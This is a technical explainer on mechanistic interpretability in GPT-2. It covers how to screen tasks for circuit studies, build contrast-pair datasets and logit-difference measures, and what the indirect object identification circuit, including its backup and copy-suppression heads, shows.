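The model has to be able to do the task, or there is nothing to explain. A quick test is to write about fifty prompts and count how often the right answer outscores a plausible wrong one, where guessing would give 50%. It also helps to record the probability of the right answer, since a model can rank "Mary" above "John" while giving both a low probability.

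Redwood asked only that the model's output correlate with the heuristic's answer, so the right answer needn't be the model's first choice. That makes sense for patching, which works as long as the output differs between two prompts. But a correlation can come from something much cruder than the heuristic. One reader suggested studying unit conversion, as in "Fresno is 204 miles (" followed by "329 km". GPT-2 small mostly got the format right and the number wrong. Haoxing Du, replying for Redwood, thought the model might be using very rough heuristics, such as predicting a three-digit number. Its guesses would then correlate with the true distance without any conversion, and a researcher could end up searching for a conversion circuit that doesn't exist.

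The remedy is to look for inputs on which the model fails. Nanda stresses this because beginners tend to invent elaborate explanations for simple behaviours. In the Fresno example, a researcher could vary the mileage within a range that always gives a three-digit answer and see whether the model's answer changes with it.

Simple word statistics are the most common crude explanation for a behaviour and deserve a separate check. Nanda warns that when GPT-2 completes "Danielle Darieux's mother tongue is" with "French", it may not be recalling a fact about the actress. It may have learned to associate French-sounding names with the word "French", or to predict "French" when "Darieux" is followed at some distance by "is". Researchers call the second kind of association a skip-trigram, and a one-layer attention-only model can learn it.

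Two edits to the prompt help tell these apart. The first replaces the name with an invented one that sounds French. If "French" is still the top answer, the model can produce it without stored facts about the person. The second keeps the name and changes the question, for example to "Danielle Darieux's favourite colour is". If the probability of "French" still rises compared with the same sentence about someone else, a skip-trigram may be responsible. A third check, which takes a minute, is to run the original prompt through a one-layer attention-only model.

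A candidate that fails this test is still a behaviour of the model, but the researcher has given it the wrong name. A study of how GPT-2 associates names with languages could be a good one, but it wouldn't be a study of factual recall. Many candidate facts fail the test, as do some tasks that look grammatical. For example, the model continues "Lisa is great. I really like" with "her", which may reflect little more than an association between "her" and the name "Lisa".

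The pattern should also be common in the training data. Nanda argues that training pushes a model to devote many of its parameters to structures that come up often. Redwood wanted its findings to describe how the model behaves on text like its training data, so it was less interested in inputs that never occur there. A regular expression can count some patterns quickly. For GPT-2 the count is approximate, because OpenAI never released the training corpus and researchers have to search an open reconstruction of it. OpenAI also excluded Wikipedia pages from the corpus, so patterns familiar from encyclopaedias may be rarer in it than expected.

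This criterion excludes puzzles that people make up to see what a model will do, such as showing it "Mike is large -> large is Mike" and having it reverse a second sentence. Induction on random tokens passes because the criterion applies to patterns rather than exact strings, and repetition is common in ordinary text.

### Checking that the methods will work

A short program should be able to solve the task, as it can with IOI, because the program supplies both a hypothesis and the right answers. Redwood's "gold standard" was a task that a Python function could solve, though Redwood would also consider tasks that needed a person to supply the answers. A researcher can test this by trying to write the function. If half an hour's work shows that it needs a dictionary of world knowledge or a judgement about tone, the task fails.

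More than one short program can often produce the same behaviour. The docstring researchers listed three that would predict the right argument. The model could find the previous docstring line's argument in the function's definition and take the one after it. It could count lines, so that the third line gets the third argument. Or it could rule out the arguments that have already appeared twice. They were fairly sure the model used at least the first two. To study the first alone, they added extra arguments to the definition so that the other methods would give wrong answers, and accuracy fell from about 75% to 56%.

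IOI has the same ambiguity. In its request, Redwood gave the rule as "fill in the name that appeared only once so far", which produces the same answer as "give the name that isn't the subject" on every standard prompt. The rules no longer match if an extra sentence mentions Mary again. So a better version of the test is to write two programs that solve the task and look for a prompt on which their outputs differ.

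The answer should be a single token. Nanda gives two reasons. Once the first token of an answer is in the text, the rest is much easier to predict and may involve other, simpler circuits. Two different answers can also begin with the same token, which makes comparing them at that position useless. The researcher should run every answer through the model's tokenizer, including the space before each word. In the tokenizer that Nanda's toy models use, " Claire" with a space is one token, but without the space it becomes "Cl" and "aire". Email addresses and most full names are longer than one token, though both Redwood and Nanda listed email addresses as a task. Researchers can still study such answers one token at a time, with some extra work.

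The behaviour should also have one natural right answer and one natural wrong answer, such as "Paris" and "Rome" after a sentence about the Eiffel Tower, so that the researcher can compare their logits. The researcher should be able to name the wrong answer before looking at the model's output. If they can only find one by looking at the model's mistakes, the comparison will mean something different on each prompt. Predicting a capital letter after a full stop is unsuitable because thousands of tokens would be right and thousands would be wrong.

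Patching needs a contrast pair, meaning two prompts that are as similar as possible but have different right answers. A behaviour with two possible answers may not have such a pair. Trying to write five pairs, each with two prompts of equal token length, will usually show whether it does. For IOI, changing the second "John" to "Mary" is enough. If a reply depends on the mood of a whole paragraph, any edit large enough to reverse the answer also changes much else.

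Nanda recommends starting with the smallest model that can do the task, because it is easier to analyse and the result makes larger models easier to approach. To find it, researchers can run the same prompts on smaller and smaller models in a family until performance drops to chance. Tasks that only large models can do are therefore unsuitable for a first project.

The smallest model that can do a task is not always the right one to study, however. *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* (2026) describes models trained from scratch only on a symbolic version of IOI. One with a single layer and two attention heads got every answer right. GPT-2 small uses 26 heads for IOI, and it learned the task while learning to predict web text in general. The two-head model shows how few heads IOI requires, but not how a language model does it. It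 therefore makes sense to choose the smallest model of the kind the study is about. Even then, other models of that size may use a different mechanism. Nanda noted that GPT-Neo, at the same size as GPT-2 small, seemed to solve IOI through its MLP layers.

The last criterion is that the task should depend mostly on attention heads moving information, not on MLPs. A task that relies on MLPs is a harder case. A useful first check is whether the answer appears in the prompt, where the model could in principle find and copy it. Otherwise, as with a fact or a sum, the model has to produce the answer from something stored in its weights. Trying the prompts on an attention-only model is a more direct check, because success there means the task can be done without MLPs.

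Ablating the MLP layers can be a misleading test. Removing the first MLP layer of GPT-2 small ruins the model's performance on practically everything. Nanda suspects that later layers use this layer's output as the real encoding of the input token, so its importance probably has nothing to do with the task being studied.

### Five candidates screened

The table applies the nine criteria to five tasks. Four come from the lists above, and the fifth, two-digit addition, is on Nanda's list for larger models.

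| | IOI | Acronyms | Subject-verb agreement | Factual recall | Two-digit addition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Model can do it** | Yes, in GPT-2 small | Yes; Nanda calls GPT-2 small "pretty good" at it | Yes on Redwood's example; try other nouns | For some facts, so check each one | Not in small models; GPT-J gets 15% and GPT-NeoX 50% |
| **Word statistics don't explain it** | Pass: the same two names give opposite answers | Pass for invented bodies; "Central Intelligence Agency" may be memorised | Partly: "cabinet" favours "is", but "keys" alone may favour "are" | Doubtful: "Darieux" may suggest "French" by itself | Mostly pass, though a model may have memorised common sums |
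| **Common in training data** | Yes according to Redwood, but hard to count | Yes, and a regular expression finds them | Yes, though less so with a misleading noun in between | Varies from fact to fact | Unclear, since sums come in many formats |
| **Short program solves it** | Yes: give the name that appeared once | Yes: join the first letters | Yes for a template; free text needs a grammatical parser | No: it needs a table of facts | Yes |
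| **One-token answer** | Yes, if the names are well chosen | Often not | Yes: "is" or "are" | Yes, if the facts are well chosen | Depends on how the tokenizer splits numbers |
| **Two natural answers** | Yes: the two names | No obvious wrong answer | Yes: "is" and "are" | Yes, when facts come in pairs, such as Paris and Rome | No: many wrong sums are possible |
| **Contrast pairs** | Change the repeated name | Change one of the words | Change "keys" to "key" | Change the landmark, keeping the token count equal | Change one digit |
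| **Smallest capable model** | GPT-2 small, or smaller if one can do it | GPT-2 small, or smaller if one can do it | GPT-2 small, or smaller if one can do it | Nanda suggests a 12-layer model with more readable neurons | A model with billions of parameters |
| **Mostly moves information** | Yes: it copies a name | Mostly, but it must also get from a word to its first letter | Partly: it carries singular or plural to the verb | No: the answer isn't in the prompt | No: it must combine the digits |

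IOI comes out best, and its only weakness is that it's hard to count how often it occurs. Redwood preferred acronyms because it cared about that count and didn't ask for single tokens or paired answers. Nanda, who asked for both, called IOI a great example. The two groups were working on the same kind of problem at the same time, but they would have reasonably ranked the two tasks differently because their criteria differed.

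Prompts for testing subject-verb agreement need some care. In "The keys to the cabinet", the misleading noun "cabinet" is useful because without it the model could choose the verb from the word just before it. Even with it, the model could be adding up weak preferences from every noun, with "keys" counting for more. Swapping the nouns, as in "The cabinet with the keys", would help to show whether their grammatical roles matter.

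Better prompts can't fix the problems with factual recall and addition as case studies. To learn how models store facts, researchers have to study something that isn't in the prompt and probably involves MLPs. Nanda graded both tasks C. He considered GPT-J's 15% accuracy on addition good enough to suggest that "something real should be happening", and it is far above chance. Du had tried to get GPT-2 small to add in realistic text and concluded that it was quite bad with numbers, although it had clearly learned their rough order. Addition therefore fails on the first row for GPT-2 small, so there is no need to check the remaining rows.

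### Convenience, validity and what gets left out

Some of these criteria are only for convenience. A study takes longer if the answer has three tokens, the model is larger than necessary, or the task relies on MLPs, but its conclusion can still be true. A researcher with a good reason to study a harder behaviour can drop these criteria.

Checking that the model can do the task, and that word statistics don't explain its success, helps make a study valid. Without these checks, a study may carefully describe the mechanism of a behaviour the model doesn't have. Further analysis of the model's internals can't correct this mistake, because it lies in the description of the behaviour.

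The other criteria affect both how easy a behaviour is to study and how valid the conclusions are. Contrast pairs make patching possible and control for whatever the two prompts have in common, so a study without them needs some other control. Having two natural answers helps in the same way. How common the behaviour is in the training data mostly affects how far a result can be trusted to describe the model's ordinary operation, since a mechanism found only on strange inputs may be real but rarely used. Being able to describe the behaviour with a short program is mainly a convenience, but it threatens validity if the researcher assumes that the model must be running that program.

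Behaviours that pass all nine criteria will be a skewed sample of what language models do, which is the streetlight problem again. Few will draw on stored knowledge, and few will be found only in large models. The sample will exclude behaviours that unfold over a sentence or a page, because their answers aren't single tokens, and behaviours that depend on many weak cues, because no small edit to the prompt switches them off. It will also exclude rare behaviours, even those people want to understand.

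The first criterion, that the model succeeds at the task, excludes its mistakes from study. A researcher who wants to know why a model makes a certain mistake should instead check that it makes the mistake reliably. Most of the other checks still apply, with the usual wrong answer in place of the right one.

The way researchers find candidates also biases the selection. Players in the guessing game could suggest only regularities they could notice, and the readers who wrote to Redwood had to be able to state a rule. Comparing losses depends less on human intuition, but it misses any behaviour that the smaller model performs equally well. Using more than one method helps, as does recording the rejected candidates and the criterion each one failed. Keeping this record takes almost no time and lets readers see how much selection preceded the published case.

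## Building the prompts and the measure

When a behaviour passes the screening, the researcher has only an idea and a few dozen prompts. Patching and ablation require a dataset of prompts with the same structure, and a number for how strongly the model favours the right answer. Mistakes at this stage are serious because their effects look like facts about the model. In early work on IOI, one badly chosen average made important attention heads appear to do almost nothing.

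### From a few prompts to a template

The researcher first looks only at prompts and outputs, changing one part of a working prompt at a time and recording the most probable next tokens. For IOI, that means changing the names, their order, the place, the object and the verb. Parts that make little difference can become slots in a template, while those that make a large difference either belong to the behaviour or are a nuisance that the template should exclude.

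The next step is to try to break the behaviour. Wang and colleagues inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" between the two clauses, so that both names appeared twice. GPT-2 small then preferred "John" 23.4% of the time, compared with 0.7% on ordinary IOI prompts. To check whether any extra sentence would have this effect, they also tried one about John. The failure rate was only 0.4%, which showed that the second "Mary" was responsible. They designed these prompts after finding the circuit, but acknowledged that someone could have found them without it. It is better to find such prompts before looking for the circuit, because they show that the model relies partly on which name is repeated, but must also use something else, since it still got about three-quarters of the prompts right when both names appeared twice.

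The researcher can then decide on the template. Wang and colleagues wrote 15, filled them from a list of 100 English first names and a hand-made list of 20 common words for the places and objects, and used each template with the names in both orders. If the correct name always came second, a model could get every prompt right by copying the second name. Using several templates helps guard against quirks of wording, although the model may use different circuits for different templates. It also helps to read the filled templates. Two of the 15 describe a long argument, after which "John said to", rather than one person giving something to another.

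All the words that can fill a slot should have the same number of tokens. Patching copies what a component produced at one position into the same position in another run. If a name takes two tokens in one prompt and one in the other, every later token shifts by one position, and the patch puts the activation for "gave" where the activation for "a" belongs. Wang and colleagues therefore used only one-token words. They also averaged each head's output only within a template, because the same position may hold a verb in one template and a conjunction in another.

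### Contrast pairs

For patching, each clean prompt needs a partner, and the researcher has to decide how the two differ. Heimersheim and Nanda list several partners for a sentence whose names run "John and Mary … John", where the right answer is "Mary", and each lets the researcher trace something different.

| Names in the partner | What changes | What patching can trace |
|---|---|---|
| John and Alice … John | The recipient's name | Where the model represents that name |
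| John and Mary … Mary | Who gives and who receives | The recipient's name and position |
| Mary and John … Mary | The two names trade places throughout | The recipient's name, but not its position |
| John and Mary … Alice | No name is repeated | Components that respond to the repetition |
| Alice and Bob … Charlie | Every name, and the repetition | All the components involved |

Suppose a head tracks only whether the recipient was mentioned first or second. It will show up with the partner in the second row, but not with the one in the third, where the recipient is still mentioned second. Running both partners distinguishes a head that carries a name from one that carries a position.

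Heimersheim and Nanda recommend small changes for exploring, because these narrow down what each component tracks. To confirm a finished hypothesis, the researcher should instead vary everything it covers, corrupt every component outside the proposed circuit, and check whether the behaviour survives.

Writing partner prompts takes work, and some researchers have avoided it by adding random noise to the encoding of the key word. Zhang and Nanda compared this with replacing the word with a similar one, such as "The Eiffel Tower" with "The Colosseum", in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023). Earlier research using noise suggested that GPT-2 XL recalls such facts mainly in its early-to-middle MLP layers. Zhang and Nanda found the same peak with noise, but with replacement it was two to five times lower and hardly stood out. On IOI, noise made one head look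 harmful, although Wang and colleagues had evidence that the head helps.

Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise puts the model into states that ordinary text never produces, and so breaks the mechanism they want to study. They recommend replacement but don't claim that results from noise are illusory. On some arithmetic tasks, replacement gave the sharper peak.

### The logit difference

The usual measure for a task with two natural answers is the logit difference:

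logit difference = logit of the right answer − logit of the wrong answer

Suppose the model gives "Mary" a logit of 18.2 and "John" a logit of 14.6. The difference is 3.6. The softmax makes each token's probability proportional to e raised to the power of its logit, so

P("Mary") / P("John") = e^(18.2 − 14.6) = e^3.6 ≈ 37.

If the logit for "Mary" is 3.6 higher than the logit for "John", "Mary" is about 37 times as probable. A difference of zero means the two are equally probable, and −3.6 means "John" is about 37 times as probable. Each additional unit multiplies the odds in favour of "Mary" by about 2.7. Wang and colleagues measured an average difference of 3.56 in GPT-2 small over 100,000 IOI prompts.

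The subtraction cancels anything that raises both logits equally. If an MLP layer adds 2 to the logit of every name because the grammar calls for a person, "Mary" rises to 20.2 and "John" to 16.6, and the difference is still 3.6. This suits a study of how the model chooses between the names, because the measure excludes the effect of components that only make names in general more likely.

Probability has no such property, and it also distorts the size of an effect. Suppose a component adds 2 to the logit of "Mary" and doesn't change any other logit. The probability of "Mary" rises by about 6 percentage points if it started at 1%, by 38 points if it started at 50%, and by less than 2 points if it started at 98%.

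Zhang and Nanda also found that measuring probability can miss components that work against the right answer. In a corrupted run, the probability of "Mary" may already be near zero, so such a component can barely lower it further, whereas the logit difference can keep falling. With word replacement on IOI, the logit difference identified both of the main heads known to push against the right name, while probability identified only one.

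Because of this cancellation, the logit difference doesn't show whether the model is likely to produce either name. A difference of 3.6 could mean that the model gives "Mary" a probability of 49% and "John" 1.3%, or that it gives them 0.49% and 0.013% and nearly all the probability to other words. In the second case, the researcher would be studying a preference that almost never affects what the model writes. The difference also doesn't show whether a patch raised the logit for "Mary" or lowered the one for "John". Recording both logits and the probability of the right answer provides this information without extra runs.

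Answers of several tokens are harder to compare, partly because two of them may share a first token. A researcher could add up the log probabilities of all the tokens in each answer, but each later token's probability depends on the ones before it, so the model has to run on the prompt with part of the answer attached.

The softmax total also fails to cancel when answers are longer than one token, even if they start with different tokens. At the first token, both answers share the same softmax total, so it cancels when they are compared. By the second token, each answer follows a different text and has its own total. The measure then partly reflects how predictable the rest of each name is once it has begun, which is unrelated to who received the drink. The simplest solution is to choose answers that differ in their first token, measure only that token, and limit the claim to it.

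### Scoring a patch

Researchers usually rescale the effect of a patch so that they can compare results across prompts and tasks. With each term standing for a logit difference, the score is

(patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted).

Take a clean prompt with a difference of 3.6 and a partner in which Mary gives and John receives. The researcher keeps measuring "Mary" minus "John", so the corrupted run gives about −3.6. Copying one head's clean output into the corrupted run raises this to −1.8. The score is

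(−1.8 − (−3.6)) / (3.6 − (−3.6)) = 1.8 / 7.2 = 0.25.

A score of 0 means that the patch had no effect, and 1 means that it fully restored the clean result. A head that scores 0.25 restores a quarter of the gap between the corrupted and clean results. A negative score means that patching the component moved the result further from the clean one. The scores of several components needn't add up to 1, because one may work through another or duplicate it.

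After this patch, the model still favours "John" by about 6 to 1. A measure that counted changed answers would record no effect, which is why Heimersheim and Nanda warn against all-or-nothing measures. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) uses a graded measure for patching in the other direction, for the same reason. Its main measure is the fraction of the logit difference that a patch destroys, and its secondary measure is the share of answers that flip. A patch that cuts the difference from 3.6 to 0.4 destroys 89% of it without flipping the answer.

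The score becomes unreliable when the clean and corrupted runs have nearly the same logit difference. If the two differences are 0.3 and 0.1, a shift of only 0.1 scores 0.5, which looks more impressive than the effect of the head in the example above. Reports of the score should therefore include the raw logit differences.

### Choosing what replaces an ablated component

Replacing a component's output with an average requires choosing which prompts to average over. The IOI team made the wrong choice in an early version of the work. They averaged each ablated head's output over IOI prompts built from the same template, which made heads that detect a repeated name seem to matter very little.

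Averaging over prompts removes what varies between them and keeps what they have in common. The repeated name was "John" in one prompt and "Lisa" in another, so averaging removed the information about which name was repeated. But every IOI prompt repeats some name, so the average still contained the information that a repetition had occurred, and later heads could use it.

Suppose, for example, one of these heads writes a signal of 5 meaning "this name has appeared before", along with details of the name that average out to zero. Its average output over IOI prompts is also 5, so the ablation replaces 5 with 5. The model behaves as before, and the researcher wrongly concludes that the head is unimportant.

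The team fixed this by averaging over the three-name sentences in the published study, which they called the ABC distribution. An example is "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Charlie gave a drink to". No name is repeated, so the average signal is close to 0, and replacing 5 with 0 removes the signal.

Anyone choosing replacement prompts can make the same check by listing everything the prompts have in common, since an average will preserve it. If a component is hypothesised to detect some property, that property must not be on the list. If the prompts differ too much, the average removes too much information. An average over random web text would also remove the sentence's grammar, and any component that helps the model follow English could then look like part of the IOI circuit.

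### What an average over prompts conceals

Template datasets are small enough to run in full, at least on a small model. *GPT-2 Sometimes Fails at IOI*, a 2024 post, describes a test of GPT-2 small on about 9 million prompts, covering every filling of the original templates in which the giver's name comes first. The model gave the wrong name a higher probability on 1.348% of them, or roughly 125,000. GPT-2 Medium failed on 4,143 prompts (0.044%) and GPT-2 Large on 5,986 (0.064%).

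The rate for GPT-2 small is about twice the 0.7% that Wang and colleagues found, and their sample of 100,000 was too large for chance to explain the gap. Name order may explain it instead, because their sample included both orders.

The model failed more often with some names than with others. When Lisa was the giver and Katie the recipient, the average logit difference was 0.018, with a standard deviation of 1.19. *GPT-2 Sometimes Fails at IOI* gives no failure rates for individual names, but if the values are roughly normally distributed, these figures imply that about half the prompts for this pair fail. With Alicia, Michelle, Samantha or Lindsay as the recipient, the averages were between 0.20 and 0.28, which implies failure rates of around 40%.

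When Lisa gave something to people other than Katie, GPT-2's average logit difference was about 1.8, or odds of 6 to 1 for the right name. The model is worse at these prompts than at most, but it can still do the task, so the post's summary that GPT-2 does not do IOI for Lisa goes too far.

An overall average would not reveal this. A hundred names make 9,900 ordered pairs, so even if half of the Lisa and Katie prompts fail, they add only about 0.005 percentage points to the total failure rate. A random set of 300 prompts would probably not include the pair. Researchers could report an average of 3.56, find a circuit that accounts for it, and claim that the circuit works for any two names. The list also contains only common English names of one token each, so the result doesn't show whether the circuit works for rarer names.

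Running both halves of a contrast pair would help to explain the failures. As a rough model, the logit difference is s + b when Katie is the recipient, where s comes from working out who receives the object and b is a fixed preference for "Katie" over "Lisa". When Lisa is the recipient, it is s − b. Here s + b is about 0. If s − b were 4, s would be 2 and b would be −2, so the IOI mechanism would be working, but a preference for "Lisa" would cancel its effect when Katie is the recipient. If s − b were also near 0, the mechanism itself would be failing on this pair. Averaging the two halves removes b, which is a good reason to include both in the dataset.

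### Two accuracies for the same task

Moghadasi and Ghaderi reported in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (May 2026) that GPT-2 small got 239 of 300 IOI prompts right, or 79.7%. They described this as within the range that Wang and colleagues had reported. But Wang and colleagues' 2022 paper gives 99.3%, and the two studies count success differently.

Wang and colleagues (2022) compare only the two names, so a prompt is a success if "Mary" has a higher logit than "John", even if some third word has a higher logit than either. Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) let the model write three tokens, choosing the most probable one each time, and counted a success only if the first word was exactly the recipient's name. If the model's first choice is "the", its second is "Mary" and its tenth is "John", it succeeds under the 2022 definition but fails under the stricter 2026 one. The right name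 had an average probability of only 49% in the 2022 paper, which suggests that the stricter definition would lower the success rate, because another word could be more probable.

Most of the audit's failures came from prompts in which the object was "the keys". The model failed on 42 of these 45 prompts (93.3%), but on only 19 of the other 255 (7.5%). After "John gave the keys to", a natural continuation is "the", as in "the keys to the car". If the model wrote "the" while still ranking "Mary" above "John", it failed to produce a name but still performed IOI in the 2022 sense.

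The prompts differed too, so the definition may not explain the whole gap. The audit used 29 names, eight objects and four sentence patterns. Moghadasi and Ghaderi say the objects came from the original IOI lists, but the published templates put "a" before a one-token object, so "the keys" doesn't fit. Scoring the audit's 300 prompts by both definitions would show how much of the gap comes from the definition and how much from the prompts.

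The same phrase also distorted what the audit found inside the model. The audit compared sparse autoencoder features on failed and successful prompts. The feature that differed most, labelled "cryptographic keys", was about 56 times as active on failures. This suggested the neat explanation that the model represented door keys as encryption keys and failed to track the names.

Moghadasi and Ghaderi tested that explanation by removing the feature. If it were right, accuracy on the "keys" prompts should have improved, but it fell slightly, from 6.7% to 4.4%. They also generated four more sets of 300 prompts with different random seeds. Overall accuracy across the five sets ranged from 79.7% to 85.7%, and the model failed on at least 75% of the "keys" prompts in each, but the "cryptographic keys" feature ranked first only in the original set. When they left out the "keys" prompts, the number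 of features that differed significantly dropped from 146 to 5. Most of the apparent evidence about IOI failures was therefore about one word in one slot. Breaking accuracy down by name, place and object before analysing the model's internals would have revealed this in minutes.

### Keeping or dropping the failures

Some researchers would remove the failed prompts before looking for a circuit, and they have a reasonable case. The model doesn't show the behaviour on those prompts and may be doing something else, and a clean logit difference near zero can make the patching score meaningless.

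But removing failures also biases the sample, making the mechanism look better than it is. In the rough model above, a prompt passes the filter if s + b is greater than zero, so the filter favours prompts on which a fixed preference for one name helps. If it removes only one prompt from a contrast pair, the effects of that preference no longer cancel. The researcher should keep or drop each pair as a whole.

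How much this matters depends on the failure rate. The model fails on only 0.7% of IOI prompts, so removing them would hardly change the main averages. Zhang and Nanda used 145 pairs of factual prompts on which GPT-2 XL was right only 49% of the time, so a filter would discard about half the data. In the audit, a filter would have removed 42 of the 45 "keys" prompts, and the most informative result with them.

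A sensible compromise is to explore using pairs where the model answers both prompts correctly, then repeat the main measurements on the unfiltered set. The report should give the success rate before filtering, because a circuit found only on correct answers explains how the model does the task when it succeeds.

### Checking a dataset before the search

Software can now do some of these checks. *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Seth, Gosalia and colleagues, July 2026) introduced CircuitKIT, a library that includes thirteen methods for finding circuits automatically. Most of these methods need contrast pairs. Seth and colleagues think the difficulty of making such pairs has largely confined automatic searches to a few standard tasks.

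A user can give CircuitKIT a table of questions and answers, along with templates that turn each row into a clean prompt and a corrupted one. For data that it imports automatically from a public collection, the library grades the dataset before spending any computation on a search. It checks, among other things, whether

- the two halves of each pair have the same number of tokens
- each answer is a single token
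- the model already gives the right answer often enough
- the logit difference is large enough to provide a signal
- the answers are balanced and the pairs are not duplicates.

The result is green, yellow or red, with suggested fixes. Green means the dataset passed the checks, yellow means the search may be noisy, and red means the dataset is unsuitable.

If the two questions in a pair have different token counts, CircuitKIT normally drops the pair, though it can add neutral tokens to the corrupted question instead. Dropping pairs prevents false signals from misaligned positions, but it may leave the dataset with fewer long or unusual names.

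The library can also generate the corrupted prompt in each pair. It can replace a named person or place with another of the same type, exchange a content word for a similar one, or reverse who did what to whom. It can also paraphrase a prompt or add an irrelevant sentence, but these edits are meant to leave the right answer unchanged, so they are useful only for testing whether a circuit is robust, not for finding it.

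A passing result wouldn't rule out the errors described above. None of the checks that Seth and colleagues name breaks accuracy down by the word in each slot, so a dataset could pass on its average even if the model nearly always failed on "the keys". The checks also don't test whether the average used for an ablation still contains the information the researcher wants to remove.

Some behaviours don't fit the format. CircuitKIT can search for a circuit in 15 of its 16 built-in tasks. The exception is IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions. According to Seth and colleagues, this is because following instructions has no natural contrast pair. Changing the instruction changes what counts as following it. A good reply also has many tokens and can take many forms, so there is no single right token to compare with a wrong one.

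Two of the library's methods need only clean prompts. IBCircuit learns which components it can suppress while preserving performance, and CD-T splits each activation into relevant and irrelevant parts and follows both through the model. These methods help when a task has a definite answer but no obvious partner prompt, although without a partner they can't control for what the two prompts would share. They still need a measurable output to preserve or trace, which is hard to define for instruction-following in general. CircuitKIT therefore uses IFEval only for evaluation, such as checking whether a model still follows instructions after parts of it are removed.

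## The indirect object study from choice of task to test of the circuit

Wang and colleagues describe the IOI circuit as carrying out a three-step algorithm. For "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", the steps are:

1. Find all the names so far (John, Mary, John).
2. Remove any name that occurs more than once (John).
3. Output the name that is left (Mary).

They traced the circuit backwards from the output. For each head, they used path patching to replace what it sent directly to the logits with what it sent on a three-name sentence, and measured how far the logit difference fell. This identified the heads that write the answer. They then repeated the experiment to find the heads that influence those, and so on back towards the input. Whenever they found a new group, they looked at where its heads attended and designed a test of what the heads seemed to do.

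### The circuit in the order information flows

Heads are numbered by layer and then by place within the layer, starting from zero, so 9.6 is head 6 of layer 9.

| Class | Heads | Active at | Attends mainly to |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Previous-token** | 2.2, 4.11 | "and" | first "John" |
| **Duplicate-token** | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | second "John" | first "John" |
| **Induction** | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | second "John" | "and" |
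| **S-inhibition** | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | "to" | second "John" |
| **Name mover** | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | "to" | "Mary" |
| **Negative name mover** | 10.7, 11.10 | "to" | "Mary" |
| **Backup name mover** | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | "to" | one or both names |

The model detects the repeated name by two routes. The duplicate-token heads attend from the second "John" to the first. The induction heads, with the help of the previous-token heads, attend from the second "John" to "and", the word after the first "John". Later heads use the induction heads' output as a sign that "John" is a repeat, not as a prediction that "and" comes next. Wang and colleagues did not investigate how the output comes to serve this purpose. They also called three of the duplicate-token and induction heads (0.10, 5.8 and 5.9) "fuzzy", because their attention is spread over other tokens too.

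The S-inhibition heads (S for subject) carry this information to the end of the sentence. From the final "to", they attend to the second "John" with an average probability of 0.51, and they write into the queries of the name movers so that the name movers attend less to "John". When the researchers patched this route for all four heads at once, the name movers attended more to the first "John" and less to "Mary".

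The name movers then attend to "Mary", with an average probability of 0.59, and copy the name to the output. To check that these heads copy names in general, the researchers calculated from the weights what each head would write if it attended only to a given name. The name was among the five highest-scoring tokens in more than 95% of 1,000 samples, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

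### Positions instead of names

The S-inhibition heads could make the name movers avoid the name "John", or avoid the place where "John" first appeared. Wang and colleagues called these the token signal and the position signal. To separate them, they replaced the S-inhibition heads' output with the output of the same heads on altered prompts.

Swapping the names in the first clause gives "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The repeated name is still "John", but it now comes second in the first clause. Patching from such prompts reverses only the position signal, and this lowered the logit difference from 3.55 to −0.99, so the model preferred "John". Putting random names in the same places keeps the position signal but makes the token signal irrelevant, and patching from those prompts lowered the logit difference only to 2.45.

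Across six combinations, the results fitted a simple sum:

logit difference ≈ 2.31 · position + 0.99 · token

Here, position is 1 if the position signal is correct and −1 if it is reversed. Token is 1 if the token signal is correct, 0 if it concerns an unrelated name, and −1 if it is reversed. The position signal matters more than twice as much as the token signal. The average error was 7% of the original logit difference.

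The position seems to be relative, something like "the same name occurred so many tokens ago". Adding words to the start of the sentence shifts both mentions of "John" equally, and this left the logit difference practically unchanged. The signal comes from the duplicate-token and induction heads. Reversing the position information in their output had at least 88% of the effect of reversing it in the S-inhibition heads, while changing the name had less than 8%.

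The three-step algorithm therefore describes what the circuit achieves better than it describes how the circuit works. The second step removes a name, whereas the heads mostly pass on a position in the text. A position is enough in these templates because there are only two names to choose between, each in a known place. If "John" had appeared in several places before the last clause, passing on one of those positions might not be enough.

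### Backup heads and heads that oppose the answer

The researchers knocked out all three name movers to check whether they had missed any heads with the same role. They expected the behaviour to fail, but the logit difference fell by only 5%. Other heads had taken over, and a second round of path patching showed which ones.

Four of these backup name movers behave much like ordinary name movers, and two attend equally to both names and copy both. Another favours "John", and the last attends to the second "John" and writes in the direction opposite to that name. Wang and colleagues kept the eight heads that had an effect above 2% and didn't already belong to another class. They called this choice arbitrary and said that the exact selection made little difference to how the circuit behaved.

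The size of the circuit therefore depends partly on which heads the researchers chose to include. Wang and colleagues count 26 heads in the paper, but 28, also in seven classes, in their abstract on the website of ICLR, a machine learning conference. They also give 28 in an almost identical abstract submitted to a workshop at NeurIPS, another such conference. This suggests that 28 was an earlier count, but neither abstract lists the heads, so we can't tell which two the team dropped or why.

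The negative name movers were just as unexpected. They attend to "Mary" like the name movers, but lower its logit, and removing their direct effect increases the model's confidence in the right answer. Wang and colleagues speculated that these heads help the model hedge, because training heavily penalises confident mistakes.

McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, found a more precise explanation by studying head 10.7 on ordinary web text. After "All's fair in love and", earlier layers predict "love", a word that has just appeared. Head 10.7 attends back to "love" and lowers its logit, leaving more probability for "war". On IOI prompts, the head lowers the logit of the right answer, "Mary", for the same reason: the name movers already predict "Mary" strongly, and the name appears earlier in the text. On web text in general, suppressing such copies improves the model's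 predictions.

To measure how much of the head's behaviour copy suppression explains, they removed everything else the head does. Copy suppression alone accounted for 76.9% of the head's effect on the model's predictions across web text. They did not explain exactly when the head suppresses a copy or how strongly.

Their result also explains part of the recovery after the name movers are knocked out. Once nothing predicts "Mary" strongly, the negative heads have little to suppress, so they stop lowering the score. McDougall and colleagues attributed 39% of the recovery on IOI to this effect. The backup heads work by a different mechanism. Copy suppression also occurs in models trained without dropout, a method that randomly switches off parts of a network during training, so at least this part of the recovery doesn't require dropout. Wang and colleagues had guessed that backup arises from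 dropout.

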